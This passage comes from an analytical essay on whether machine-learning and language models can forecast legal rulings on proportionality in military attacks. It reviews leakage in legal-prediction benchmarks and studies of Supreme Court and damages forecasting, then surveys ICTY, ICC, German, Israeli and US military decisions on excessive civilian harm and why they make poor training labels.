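| No giveaways in training or test | 61.62 |
| Only the 200 giveaways | 56.07 |
| Law PhD students with the same summaries | about 51 |

A model given only the phrases that give away the outcome outscored specialists in employment law, so a good score on texts like these doesn't prove that a model has learned anything about employment disputes. But the model given the texts without those phrases lost less than one point, so it used other patterns instead.

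Both results depend on a rough list of phrases. A law professor and a PhD candidate who checked 30 of them agreed with each other on 73 per cent, and the professor agreed with the language model on only 53 per cent. One phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", is also part of the ordinary name for a type of wage claim. Some of the 56.07 may therefore reflect which kinds of claim tend to succeed, and a lawyer could know that in advance.

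The figure of 61.62 needs even more caution. It shows that a model can still categorise cases after obvious clues are removed, but it is little evidence of how well the same model would do with a claim form on the day a worker files it. Deleting telltale phrases does not restore the facts that a judge left out or undo the judge's choice between two accounts of events.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Multi-Legal-Bench*, found cruder leaks in tests that take their labels from court registries. In one task, models had to name the form of a Dutch court document. A keyword search without any model got 96 per cent right, compared with 50 per cent for always giving the most common answer, because the documents have their type printed near the top. After Ovcharov masked those words, one language model's accuracy fell from 100 to 52 per cent. In another task, models had to choose among seven outcomes of French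 cases from the facts alone. Seven of the nine models scored between 30 and 41 per cent, while always choosing the most common outcome scored 32 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the other two, did somewhat better than these seven on a measure that corrects for chance.

Large language models can also leak from memory, because a model trained on much of the internet may have read a ruling, or news about it, before a researcher asks it to forecast the case. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) devised a way to measure this. They split a model's explanation into single claims, find the earliest date each claim could have been public knowledge, and estimate how much each one moved the forecast. The leakage rate is the share of that influence that comes from claims that could only have been public knowledge after the forecast's cut-off date.

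Zhang and colleagues had a model forecast 100 US Supreme Court cases using only information available before a cut-off between the oral argument and the decision. When the model was simply told to respect the date, the leakage rate was 11.7 per cent and the forecasts scored 0.815, measured as 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. A system that checked each claim and removed those relying on information from after the cut-off reduced leakage to 5.9 per cent, with almost no change in the score, at 0.818. Memory of later events mattered far more when the task was to rank company shares over the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, where asking the model to review its own answer for such knowledge lowered its score from 0.704 to 0.602.

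The legal result is less reassuring than it looks. In the Supreme Court's 2024 term, 73 per cent of decisions reversed the lower court. If the 100 cases had a similar mix, someone who gave every petitioner a 73 per cent chance would have scored about 0.80 without reading anything. The model evidently recalled few rulings, since a model that recalled them would have scored close to 1. A larger model might recall more. The risk of recall is probably greater for well-known attacks, because scholars and journalists have written so much about them. When Zhang and colleagues let the model search the web with a date filter, the leakage rate on the Supreme Court cases rose to 32.5 per cent. Date filters fail partly because publishers edit pages after their listed dates.

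### Forecasts made while a case is pending

Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, come closest to what a working lawyer does. They sampled 102,721 civil cases from federal and state courts in 12 US states, with 835,190 filings and court orders. At each document, the model estimated the probability that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle.

To prevent leakage, Lera and colleagues removed the document that recorded each case's outcome and everything dated the same day or later. They calculated the past records of judges and law firms using only cases that had ended before the new one began. They trained on the earliest 80 per cent of cases and tested on the latest 20 per cent, because a real user would also have to predict later cases from earlier ones.

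In the test, the model forecast 61 per cent of outcomes correctly, clearly better than the 45 per cent it would have achieved by always answering "settlement". Most of the gain came from basic information such as the court, the area of law, the kinds of party and the stage of the proceedings, much of which a language model had extracted from the documents. A version with only this information reached 58 per cent, without comparing the text with earlier cases or using the records of judges and law firms. The most informative single features were the plaintiffs' win rates in the most similar earlier cases, an approach that resembles how Holmes's lawyer used six centuries of law reports.

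The model's accuracy varied widely with its confidence. It was right 97 per cent of the time when it gave a plaintiff's win a probability above 90 per cent, and 95 per cent of the time when it gave a loss a probability that high. It made such confident forecasts for only about one document in twenty. Forecasts in the middle of the probability range were right about half the time.

More information also did not help with the least predictable documents, where lawyers would most want it. Lera and colleagues compared their full model with one that had only the simple features. In the most predictable group of documents, the two models rarely disagreed, and when they did, the full model was right 90 per cent of the time. In the least predictable groups, they disagreed often, and each was right about as often as the other. Among cases of the same eventual length, forecasts were on average no more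 certain late in the case, after new filings, than at the start.

Lera and colleagues cannot say whether the hard cases are hard because the law leaves them open or because the decisive information is missing from the public file. They treat their figures as a lower bound on predictability, since better information could only improve the forecasts. Some of their labels are also wrong, because a case the parties settled privately counts as a loss for the plaintiff if the file shows only a dismissal.

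This pattern makes predicted approval less useful. A commander hardly needs a machine to know that flattening a village because of one sniper is unlawful. A commander might want a forecast for a case like the apartment block, but if reviewing bodies resemble American civil courts, that forecast is likely to be uncertain. A well-calibrated model would at least show the uncertainty by giving a score near the middle.

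### The US Supreme Court

The US Supreme Court has decided only 50 to 60 argued cases a term in recent years, and it tends to choose difficult ones. But it has attracted forecasters for decades because its nine justices are well known and their votes and case files are public. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) describes a contest in which Theodore Ruger and colleagues tested a simple algorithm against legal experts on cases from the 2002 term. The algorithm used six facts about each case, such as the area of law and the type of petitioner. It forecast 75 per cent of the decisions correctly, compared with 59 per cent for the experts.

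Stiglitz trained a language model on lower-court decisions, briefs and transcripts of oral argument from the 2010 to 2023 terms, and tested it on the 2024 term. The model correctly forecast 74 per cent of the justices' votes and 82 per cent of the decisions. The court reverses more often than it affirms, so always answering "reverse" would have scored 65 per cent on votes and 73 per cent on decisions. A website that pools enthusiasts' guesses did better on votes (about 80 per cent) but worse on decisions (76 per cent). The enthusiasts could follow the news and change their guesses until shortly before the ruling, whereas the model's forecast was final once oral argument ended.

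With fewer than 60 decisions in the test, the nine-point lead over always predicting "reverse" amounts to about five cases, and the lead over the humans to three or four. Stiglitz warns that results could differ in another term if the court's membership or the political climate changes. The roughly 500 votes are firmer evidence, though the nine votes in a case are not independent.

Stiglitz also checked the model's calibration, which earlier studies of the court's votes had not reported. He sorted the forecasts into ten bands by probability and compared each band with how often the justices voted to reverse. The average gap was 0.058, or about six percentage points, which is good by the standards of the field. The Brier score was 0.17. Stiglitz contrasts this with 0.35 for always forecasting reversal with certainty, but a fairer comparison is always forecasting the base rate of 65 per cent.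 That scores 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.23, so the model still does better, but by a smaller margin.

Much of this success seems to come from information about the justices. Stiglitz's model correctly predicted 90 per cent of June decisions, which include many of the court's most controversial rulings, and he suggests that the justices divide along familiar ideological lines in those cases. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) found a drawback to relying on those lines when they used four leading language models of 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4) to forecast every argued case of the term that began in October 2025. The models did well on some points, but the usual measures overstated their ability because much of their accuracy about individual justices reflected the court's ordinary ideological alignment. They also predicted too many ideological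 splits, particularly in politically charged cases that the court settled on narrow technical grounds.

Judges' ideology may be a sound basis for predicting their votes, but it is a poor guide to the law. A model that learned only that a certain panel usually sides with a certain army could produce accurate, well-calibrated scores, but they wouldn't help anyone decide whether six civilian deaths would be excessive.

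### When the question is how much

Most of these experiments ask a model to choose between two or three outcomes. A reviewer who decides whether civilian harm was excessive also has to judge an amount, without a formula. The Strasbourg court does something roughly similar when it awards money for suffering and humiliation after finding a violation. It sets the sum on what it calls an equitable basis, without a published method of calculation.

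Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is a Human Right Worth?*, compiled 14,575 of these cases. They trained models on the older judgments and tested them on 2,897 from December 2021 to March 2026. The models received the court's account of the facts, the articles it had found violated and some economic data, but nothing from the part of the judgment about compensation. This is again categorisation, because the models were given part of the court's legal decision.

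Even so, the best model was off by about €9,900 on average, while the average award in the test cases was only about €11,700. Always guessing the median award from the training cases would have been off by about €11,000, so the model reduced the error by 10.2 per cent. It was a conventional statistical model working from a list of case features. Language models did no better, whether they received worked examples, instructions to reason step by step or tools for looking up earlier awards. All the methods had trouble recognising cases in which the court awarded nothing and did badly on the largest awards.

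The best models were noticeably better at ranking the cases than at predicting the sums. Similarly, a model might learn that fifteen expected deaths are worse than six, other things being equal, without learning the point at which a reviewing body would judge a strike disproportionate, which is what a commander needs to know.

### What these courts offer a forecaster

The better results come from courts with many similar cases. Lera and colleagues could search tens of thousands of earlier cases for the 10, 50 or 1,000 that most resembled a new one. They found that disputes were most predictable in areas such as injury claims and in state courts, which handle many routine cases. Stiglitz had only about 1,000 Supreme Court decisions, but each included up to nine separate votes. He still expects unstable results on subjects that rarely reach the court. Every dataset in these experiments is far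 larger than the set of rulings on proportionality in attack.

Forecasters also benefit when the same people keep judging. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) studied 18,937 French appeal rulings on which parent a child should live with, a question on which the law gives judges wide discretion. He trained some models on the rulings of a single judge and another on the pooled rulings of many judges. The best single-judge models reached an F1 score of 92.85 per cent, against 82.63 per cent for the pooled model, which had 20 to 100 times as many examples. The single-judge models did not transfer to other judges. Zambrano took his features from the text of finished rulings, so the scores are too high to count as forecasts, but this would have raised the scores of both kinds of model.

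Lera and colleagues, by contrast, found that the judge's identity added little once they knew how similar cases had ended. The findings may differ because some laws leave judges more freedom than others. The word "excessive" leaves a great deal, so proportionality is closer to French custody law than to a dispute over an unpaid invoice. But a commission of inquiry may sit for a single conflict and then dissolve, so a model of its habits would be out of date by the time there were enough cases to train it.

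A forecaster needs to see the outcomes, too. The European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court publish every final judgment, with reasons. Many other courts publish only a selection, as Medvedeva and McBride point out. Only some losing parties appeal, so a model trained on appeals learns from an unusual set of disputes. Armies have no general duty to publish their investigators' conclusions.

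The last requirement is a full record from before the decision. American courts keep dated files of complaints, motions and briefs, so a researcher can establish what was available to read on a given day. For the apartment-block strike, the equivalent would be the targeting file as it stood when the commander gave the order, including the intelligence on the command post, the estimate of two to fifteen deaths and the other weapons available. Without that file, a researcher would have to infer what the commander knew from the reviewer's own report, and the model would again be categorising finished judgments.

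## What courts have decided about proportionality

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the UN Security Council created in 1993, rarely dealt with the proportionality rule in its 161 cases, according to *From the battlefield to the courtroom (and back)* (Bartels, 2022). Its judgments on sieges and shelling are public, and some record weapons, distances and landing points in great detail, but few contain findings on proportionality that could serve as labels. Bartels counts only one case in which the rule was a key issue and judges properly applied it to the evidence, the trial of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina. He first published that count in 2013, and a later ruling on a bridge in Mostar arguably raises it to two.

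The tribunal's statute partly explains the shortage. It did not list disproportionate attack as a crime, so prosecutors charged other offences, such as attacks on civilians or persecution. Evidence that an attack was disproportionate only helped to prove those charges. The verdict therefore never shows whether the court found an attack proportionate, and someone building a dataset to train a model would have to look for that finding in individual paragraphs of the judgments.

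### Rulings that mention proportionality without weighing anything

The tribunal's test of the "reasonably well-informed person" comes from the trial of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo for almost two years. Prosecutors accused him of a long campaign of sniping and shelling against civilians. In *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), the ICTY judges used proportionality mainly to work out intent. They added that an apparently disproportionate attack can be evidence that the attacker was aiming at civilians.

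The judges applied the test to the facts once. Mortar shells had hit a football match in a Sarajevo car park, where about 200 people, both soldiers and civilians, had gathered. There was no evidence that the gunners knew soldiers were there. The judges nevertheless concluded that even if the gunners had known and had been aiming at the soldiers, the expected harm to civilians would have been excessive. Bartels thinks they didn't need to consider this, because the gunners could not see the car park and could not direct their fire at the soldiers alone, which made the attack indiscriminate regardless of the expected harm.

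A dataset builder could record the match as "excessive", but the label would apply to a hypothetical attack in which the gunners knew about the soldiers. The judges also did not say how many deaths they would have expected or how many soldiers would have made the attack proportionate.

Other judgments are more likely to mislead a program that searches for labels. The judges who tried the Bosnian Croat general Tihomir Blaškić called the devastation of a town "out of all proportion with military necessity", but they had already found no military installation, fortification or trench there, so they had no military advantage to weigh. The judges who tried Pavle Strugar over the shelling of Dubrovnik explained the rule and then said it did not arise, because the old town contained no military objectives. The judges who tried Vlastimir Đorđević, a Serbian police general, listed the civilian deaths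 and destruction of an entire campaign in Kosovo. They concluded that the evidence weighed "convincingly" against proportionality, even in areas where Kosovo Albanian fighters were present, but did not estimate what anyone had expected from any particular attack.

A language model asked to extract the outcome of these cases would probably label Blaškić and Đorđević "disproportionate". A model trained on those labels would learn only that burning villages is unlawful. Finding the relevant passages also takes care. Bartels reports that most hits for "proportionality" in the tribunal's database concern prison sentences, provisional release and time spent in detention before judgment.

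### Twelve shells at an apartment building

In August 1995 the Croatian army retook the Krajina region from a self-proclaimed Serb republic. It fired at least 900 shells and rockets into the town of Knin in two days. Prosecutors charged Gotovina and two others with taking part in a plan to drive out the region's Serbs, partly by shelling Knin and three other towns.

To work out what the gunners had been aiming at, the judges needed to know how far a shell might stray, but the evidence on this was thin. A Dutch artillery expert described a gun the Croatian army had not used, firing from 14.5 kilometres. Internal factors could shift its shells by up to 55 metres in range, and each external factor, such as wind speed, could shift them by another 18 to 60 metres. The Croatian army's artillery chief gave an error of 70 to 75 metres in range for the guns it had used, firing from 26 kilometres.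 A UN officer who had been in Knin thought a first shot within 400 metres of the target would be acceptable.

From this, the ICTY (2011) trial judges settled on 200 metres, and accepted that shells landing within that distance of an identified military target had been aimed at it. At least 50 shells had landed farther away, scattered around Knin. The judges thought these were too many, too distant and too widely spread to be accidents, and concluded that the army had deliberately fired at civilian areas and treated the whole town as a target.

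The choice of margin mattered a great deal. About 40 of those 50 shells fell near the European monitors' building, roughly 300 metres from the nearest target, and two more fell 300 and 350 metres from a target. A 400-metre margin would therefore have covered about 42 of the 50. *Indiscriminate Attacks and the Past, Present, and Future of the Rules/Standards and* (Townley, 2017) reports that only 4.5 per cent of attacks in the whole case failed the 200-metre test.

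The judges used the 200-metre margin to decide whether the gunners had aimed at military targets, which is a question of distinction, not proportionality. They considered proportionality only in the attacks on Milan Martić, the political leader and supreme commander of the Krajina Serbs. Between 7:30 and 8 in the morning, the Croatian army fired twelve 130-millimetre shells from about 25 kilometres away at his apartment, which was in an otherwise civilian building. That evening the army shelled another residential area where it believed he was.

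The case resembles the imagined strike on a command post in an apartment block, except that artillery at that range is much less accurate than a guided bomb. The judges accepted that Martić's apartment was a military target, since shelling it could disrupt his ability to move, communicate and command. But the artillery chief admitted that the chance of hitting him was very slight and said the aim was to harass and pressure him. Civilians were likely to be on the streets at those hours. The judges found a "significant risk of a high number of civilian casualties" and held it to be excessive.

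In footnotes, the judges called the shelling of the two locations an "indicative example" and declined to say whether the fire on other targets in Knin was proportionate. Bartels finds this odd, since the circumstances of the other strikes were not very different.

The finding gives a model a rare labelled example with useful features: the calibre, the number of shells, the range, the hour, the neighbourhood, the target's rank and the slim chance of success. But it omits the two quantities the rule compares, because the judges neither estimated how many civilians would die nor explained how valuable it was to disrupt Martić's command during the offensive. A model could learn from the finding that firing long-range artillery into a residential street counts against an attack, but not whether six expected deaths would be too many.

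A group of military and academic experts, whose report Bartels discusses, thought Martić was perhaps the most valuable target in Knin and that the judges had given him too little weight. Bartels disagrees, citing the operation that killed Osama bin Laden. American officials said they had ruled out bombers and cruise missiles partly because of the likely harm to civilians. Bartels argues that if that harm was too much even for bin Laden, the judges' view of Martić, whom the army was merely harassing, was hardly unreasonable. The comparison is limited because the Americans may have been applying a policy stricter than the law. Still, the dispute shows that two people preparing training data could record quite different values for "military advantage" for the same attack.

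### Which chamber should the model learn from?

The appeal overturned the convictions without settling the question of proportionality. The five judges unanimously rejected the 200-metre standard, according to the ICTY's transcript of the appeal summary. In its written judgment, the ICTY (2012) explained that no evidence had suggested such a margin, and that the trial judges had applied it to all four towns even though the range and weather could differ. The appeal judges then held, by three votes to two, that the remaining evidence could not prove unlawful artillery attacks beyond reasonable doubt. They acquitted Gotovina and his remaining co-accused, Mladen Markač.

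On the shelling of Martić's apartment, the majority criticised the trial judges for making no "concrete assessment of comparative military advantage" and no findings on the resulting damage or casualties. But the majority said in a footnote that the appeal judges need not consider whether the finding of disproportionality was wrong, so they neither upheld nor overturned it. At the appeal hearing, prosecutors also argued that the shelling of the four towns as a whole had been disproportionate. The judges refused to consider this because the written brief had properly developed the point only for Martić, which leaves hundreds of shells without a label for proportionality.

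If a dataset records only the final verdict, every attack in the Gotovina case will be labelled "lawful" because he was acquitted. That includes the twelve shells that the only judges to decide the matter found excessive, so a model would learn the opposite of their finding. Recording the trial verdict is not much better, because it would suggest that the judges condemned the shelling of four towns for causing excessive harm, when they condemned it mostly for being aimed at civilian areas.

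Each label must apply to a particular attack and a particular legal question. The shelling of Knin, considered as an indiscriminate attack, is labelled "unlawful" for the trial chamber and "not proved" for the appeals chamber. The shelling of Martić's apartment, considered as a disproportionate attack, is labelled "excessive" for the trial chamber and left blank for the appeals chamber. The two chambers contradict each other on the first question but not quite on the second.

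When a trial chamber and an appeals chamber contradict each other, the right label depends on whose decision the model is supposed to predict. A commander who wants to know how a trial will end needs a prediction of the trial chamber's decision, and one who wants to know what will stand after an appeal needs a prediction of the final decision. A model could also learn both, with the deciding chamber as one of its inputs.

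Three trial judges found the shelling of Knin unlawful, but the appeal judges overturned that finding by three votes to two. The trial judges asked what the evidence proved, while the appeal judges first looked for legal errors and then asked whether what was left could support a conviction. A dataset builder who pooled all eight votes might record a probability of 5/8, or about 0.63, that a judge would find the attack unlawful. This would preserve the disagreement, but it would treat the judges as if they had all answered the same question.

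Bartels objects to the appeal judges' complaint about casualties, arguing that findings on the actual damage are unnecessary because the rule concerns what the attacker expected. If reviewers want such findings anyway, their decisions will depend partly on information that no commander can give the model before an attack.

### An acquittal is not a finding that the attack was lawful

A criminal court can acquit even when it suspects that the attack broke the proportionality rule. This is partly because of the burden of proof, which, as Bartels explains, reverses one of IHL's presumptions. An attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. At trial, the accused gets the benefit of the doubt, and prosecutors have to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant. If four of the fifteen residents of the apartment block might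 be fighters and nobody can tell, the commander must count all four as civilians before the strike, but the same uncertainty could help the commander at a trial over their deaths.

Courts have also long been reluctant to second-guess decisions made in battle. After the Second World War, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg cleared the German general Lothar Rendulic over a scorched-earth retreat. It said he may have "erred in the exercise of his judgement" but was guilty of no crime, because the situation as it appeared to him justified what he did. The ruling concerned military necessity, not proportionality, but courts often reason the same way in cases about combat. Labelling his decision "lawful and correct" in a dataset would be inaccurate, because the tribunal found that it was not criminal without finding that it was correct.

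Labelling every acquittal "lawful" can make much of a model's training data wrong. Suppose prosecutors bring 100 attacks to trial, 60 of which were excessive. The evidence is strong enough to convict in 15 of those, and no innocent person is convicted. The court acquits in the other 85 cases. Of those attacks, 45 were excessive, so more than half of the "lawful" labels are wrong. A model trained on these labels might be perfectly calibrated as a forecast of acquittal, giving an average probability of 0.85, although only 40 of the 100 attacks complied with the rule. More cases of the same kind would not help, since the errors all label unlawful attacks as lawful.

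In the case of the Old Bridge of Mostar, trial judges found that an attack had caused excessive harm, but the conviction was later overturned. Bosnian Croat tank fire brought down the sixteenth-century bridge in November 1993. In the trial of Jadranko Prlić and five others, the judges accepted in 2013 that the bridge was a military target, because the opposing Bosnian army used it to move troops and supplies. But its destruction also cut off Muslim residents on one bank from food and medicine and had a severe psychological effect on the city's Muslim population. The judges held that this harm was disproportionate to the military advantage and treated the destruction as a crime.

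In 2017 the appeals chamber reversed that part of the judgment, with one judge dissenting. The offence was wanton destruction not justified by military necessity. The majority held that destroying the bridge did not meet this definition, because the bridge was a military target and its destruction offered a definite advantage. The majority did not find that the civilian harm had been proportionate. The trial finding is also hard to use as a label for other attacks. Much of the harm was isolation and distress, and Henderson would leave distress out of the calculation. A model trained on the bridge case would have to treat the loss of a supply route as comparable in some way to deaths in an apartment block.

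### Decisions made before any trial

Some of the most explicit views on excessive harm come from prosecutors deciding whether to pursue a case. After NATO's 1999 bombing campaign against Yugoslavia, the ICTY's prosecutor had a committee review complaints that the alliance had committed war crimes. The committee asked whether credible information suggested that crimes might have occurred, a far lower threshold than proof at trial. In June 2000 it recommended against investigating the campaign as a whole or any particular incident.

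One of those incidents was the bombing of the Serbian state television building in Belgrade, which the committee estimated killed between 10 and 17 people. The committee thought that an attack to disrupt the military communications network was acceptable, but had doubts about an attack aimed only at propaganda. It said the civilian casualties were high but did not appear "clearly disproportionate". This is the closest the report comes to pairing a label with a number of deaths, but the number is of people who actually died, and the committee did not have an estimate of how many deaths NATO's planners had expected.

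The evidence was also one-sided. The committee relied largely on public material, including statements by NATO and its members and reports by human rights groups. When the prosecutor's office asked NATO about specific incidents, NATO replied in general terms. The committee acknowledged that in some cases the law was not clear enough or investigators were unlikely to obtain enough evidence. It also described the proportionality rule as "more easily stated than applied in practice". "Not investigated" would be an accurate label for the bombing campaign, because labelling it "lawful" would treat a lack of evidence as approval.

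German prosecutors went further in a case from Afghanistan. In September 2009, Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers, which became stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz river. Colonel Georg Klein, who commanded the German base nearby, ordered American aircraft to bomb the tankers. The bombs killed dozens of people, including civilians who had come to collect fuel. Klein had relied on aerial video and on an informant who repeatedly said by telephone that only insurgents were present.

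The Federal Prosecutor General closed the criminal investigation in April 2010. German law makes it a war crime to launch an attack while expecting, as a certainty, disproportionate civilian harm. The prosecutor found that Klein lacked the necessary knowledge because he believed he was attacking insurgents, and this was enough to close the case. The prosecutor added that even if Klein should have expected several dozen civilian deaths, those deaths would not have been disproportionate to the military advantage of destroying the tankers and killing the Taliban fighters around them.

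Used as a label, this remark would probably give the apartment-block strike a high score, since six deaths are far fewer than several dozen. The finding on Martić's apartment would lower the score. The two decisions might differ for good reasons, including the poor odds of hitting Martić and the modest aim of harassing him. But two examples are too few to train a model to separate the effects of the odds of success, the type of weapon, the number of civilians, and whether the decision came from judges or from a prosecutor closing a file.

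The ICC's statute makes launching a disproportionate attack a specific crime, which the Yugoslavia tribunal's statute did not. One scholar quoted by Bartels thinks some of the drafters wanted to make the crime "as difficult as possible" to prosecute. In 2024 the court's judges relied on it in warrants against four senior Russians over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity network in the winter of 2022–23. In March they issued warrants for Sergei Kobylash, who had commanded Russia's long-range aviation, and Viktor Sokolov, who had commanded its Black Sea Fleet. They added the former defence minister Sergei Shoigu and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, in June.

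The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that many of the targets were civilian objects. For installations that might have been military objectives, they found reasonable grounds to believe that the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive. The proportionality charge is an alternative to the charge of attacking civilian objects in the same campaign, and it applies only to installations that were military objectives.

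The court's statute requires the accused to be present at trial, so these findings cannot become verdicts unless one of the four comes into custody. Until then they rest on prosecution material that no defence lawyer has challenged. If the evidence made it 70 per cent likely that an attack was clearly excessive, a court might well issue a warrant and later acquit on the same evidence, though courts do not put such numbers on their standards of proof. A model trained on a dataset that gave both decisions the same kind of label would learn that the facts had changed, when only the standard of proof had.

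### Courts that answered a different question

Abdul Hanan, who lost two sons in the Kunduz strike, complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had not investigated their deaths effectively. In *Hanan v. Germany*, decided in February 2021, the court's Grand Chamber found that the investigation met the requirements of the right to life. The court examined the work of the German authorities, including how they had established what Klein knew. Hanan had complained only about the investigation, so the court did not decide whether the bombing was lawful.

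The case should be labelled "investigation adequate". Recording it only as a win for the state would give the correct outcome but could suggest that the court had found the attack proportionate. Conversely, a court may rule against a state for failing to investigate a strike that was proportionate. Mislabelling such rulings would be a common error in a dataset of human rights judgments, because courts can often establish that an investigation was poor even when they cannot establish what happened in the attack.

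German civil courts also heard claims from relatives of the Kunduz victims. In 2016 the Federal Court of Justice rejected them, mainly because it held that the German law on compensation for wrongs by officials does not cover military operations abroad. It added that Klein had not breached his duties, since he could not have recognised from the information available to him that civilians were present. Because this second reason concerns what Klein could have known, the judges did not have to weigh civilian deaths against the value of the tankers.

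Israel's Supreme Court addressed proportionality more directly in December 2006, when it ruled on the army's policy of killing suspected militants in the occupied territories. Human rights groups had asked it to declare the policy unlawful. The court refused to approve or forbid all such killings and held that each one must be judged on its own facts. It required the army to have well-founded information about the target and to arrest the person instead where feasible. It also required an independent investigation after each killing.

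The court illustrated proportionality with two examples. Soldiers may shoot a sniper who is firing from his porch, even if this harms an innocent neighbour or passer-by. They may not bomb the building from the air if scores of residents and passers-by would be harmed. Aharon Barak, the court's former president, wrote that the hard cases lie between these extremes. The apartment-block strike is one of them, with more victims than the first example and fewer than the second. The ruling is a valuable explanation of the law, but neither example is a past attack with a record of what the commander knew, so a dataset builder could not take a label for a real strike from it.

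In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for widespread violations in Ukraine, including unlawful military attacks. This ruling has the same limitation on a much larger scale. The judges dealt with patterns of conduct over several years, so their findings do not establish whether each strike caused excessive harm.

### How many labels are left

The decisions that say anything specific about proportionality fit in a short table, with the rulings that look relevant but do not decide it.

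| Decision | View on excessive harm | Standard or question | Label a dataset could record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galić, football match (2003) | Excessive, if the gunners had been aiming at soldiers | Criminal trial, but on an imagined version of the facts | Hypothetically excessive |
| Gotovina, Martić's apartment (2011, 2012) | Excessive at trial, undecided on appeal | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Excessive, trial level only |
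| Prlić, Old Bridge (2013, 2017) | Disproportionate at trial, conviction reversed on another ground | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Disproportionate at trial, no crime on appeal |
| NATO committee, television building (2000) | Not clearly disproportionate | Whether to open an investigation | Not investigated |
| German prosecutor, Kunduz (2010) | Not excessive, even if dozens of deaths had been expected | Whether there was enough suspicion to charge | Closed, hypothetically not excessive |
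| ICC warrants (2024) | Clearly excessive for targets that may have been military | Reasonable grounds to believe | Provisionally excessive |
| *Hanan v. Germany* (2021) | None | Duty to investigate | Investigation adequate |
| Israel's Supreme Court (2006) | None for an actual strike | Legality of a policy | None |

On a strict count, judges in these cases have weighed civilian harm against military advantage in a real attack, after a full trial, about twice. Both cases changed on appeal. The count rises to three with the football match, and to six with prosecutors' decisions and the warrants. National courts and older war crimes trials would add some more, but nothing in this literature suggests that hundreds exist. Bartels concluded that the ICC would have no case law to turn to if it tried a case of disproportionate attack.

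Six examples are too few to show whether a model works. A model that is right only 61 per cent of the time would get all six right about once in twenty tries (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). Using all six for testing would also leave none for training.

The six decisions also contain an accidental pattern of the kind that worried Pasquale and Cashwell. All four that found excessive harm came from judges, and both that found none came from prosecutors declining to pursue a case. A model could therefore classify all six correctly by learning who wrote each decision, without using civilian deaths or military advantage. The pattern arises because prosecutors write down their reasons for approving an attack when they close a case, while judges mostly see the attacks that prosecutors want to condemn.

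Researchers call labels *selective* when they exist only for cases that someone chose to review. In international courts, the selection starts earlier, with which wars reach a court. Bartels points out that proportionality matters most when an army has weapons that can separate military targets from civilians and generally tries to hit only its opponents. It has little bearing on a massacre with machetes or an attack aimed at a village. He thought it unrealistic that the states behind some of the most debated air strikes would ever come before the ICC. A model trained on the cases that do reach court would have the least data on strikes such as a guided bomb hitting an apartment block.

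The records are also selective. Townley observes that outside reviewers often lack the attacker's targeting data and so judge an attack by its effects or by the type of weapon. He cites William Fenrick, who helped draft the NATO committee's report and predicted that two versions of the law might develop. Military insiders who know the facts and the technology would produce what Fenrick called "hothouse law", and reviewers without that information would produce another version. The few labels available from international courts mostly reflect the outside reviewers' version, but a commander would give the model the kind of information that insiders have.

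## Military investigations as a source of training data

Armed forces review far more attacks than courts do, and their investigators can read the targeting file, which outside reviewers usually lack. In 2021 The New York Times obtained 1,311 American military assessments of reported civilian deaths from the air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, whereas the international cases yield only about six decisions on proportionality. The military records are numerous enough to train a model, but most do not address whether an attack was lawful.

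### From a report of deaths to a finding

Suppose an American commander orders the strike on the apartment block, and a neighbour posts a video naming eleven dead residents. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3000.17* (2023), an instruction to all US forces on civilian harm, governs how the military responds. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, described the procedure again in its August 2026 report to Congress on the previous year's operations, the *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*.

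1. **Initial review.** The video reaches a civilian harm assessment cell, a staff at the regional command. The cell establishes the date and place and searches for an American operation that could have caused the harm. If it finds none, it can recommend closing the case.
2. **Civilian harm assessment.** People who were not directly involved in the strike collect planning data, surveillance video, intelligence, news reports and, where possible, interviews. They decide whether the strike "more likely than not" harmed civilians. The commander approves their report or sends it back.
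3. **Command investigation.** The commander can order a fuller inquiry if questions remain, if someone may have misbehaved or if the case is complex. In the Army, this is usually an administrative investigation under Regulation 15-6. An officer interviews those involved, makes findings and recommends action.
4. **Legal review.** A military lawyer checks that the evidence supports the findings and that the officer followed the procedure. The commander who ordered the investigation can then accept, change or reject the findings.
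5. **Discipline.** Commanders can counsel or reprimand people, impose minor punishments without a trial, or send a case towards a court-martial. Suspected crimes go to separate criminal investigators.

The coalition in Iraq and Syria called a report "credible" if it passed the test in the second step. For the apartment block, "credible" would mean that civilians probably died and that an American bomb probably killed them. It would not mean that the deaths were excessive, or even that anyone had considered the question. The Department of War lists six purposes for a harm assessment, including finding the causes, learning from them and answering outside reports, but judging whether the attack was lawful is not one of them.

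"Non-credible" is also easy to misread, since it can mean that nobody died, that the assessors could not match the report to an American strike, or that they had too little information. Payments to families do not show that a strike was wrongful, because the Pentagon makes them to express sympathy and does not treat them as an admission of wrongdoing.

A dataset builder who labelled every strike with a "credible" report of civilian harm "unlawful" would mislabel many proportionate attacks. Of the 1,311 assessments that The New York Times examined, the military had rated 216 credible, and none of the records included a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action. If the builder instead labelled every strike without such a finding "lawful", all 1,311 would have the same label, and a model could not learn from them to distinguish lawful strikes from unlawful ones.

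### Israel's fact-finding mechanism

Israel's procedure leads more directly to a legal decision. Complaints go to the Military Advocate General, the army's most senior lawyer. If a complaint describes an obvious crime, such as looting, the Advocate General orders a criminal investigation at once. Civilian deaths in an air strike may be lawful, so those cases usually go first to the General Staff's fact-finding assessment mechanism, which the army created in 2014. Teams of officers from outside the chain of command for the attack gather the facts. The Advocate General then opens a criminal investigation or closes the case, sometimes recommending discipline or new procedures. Complainants can ask the Attorney General to review a closure and can petition the Supreme Court.

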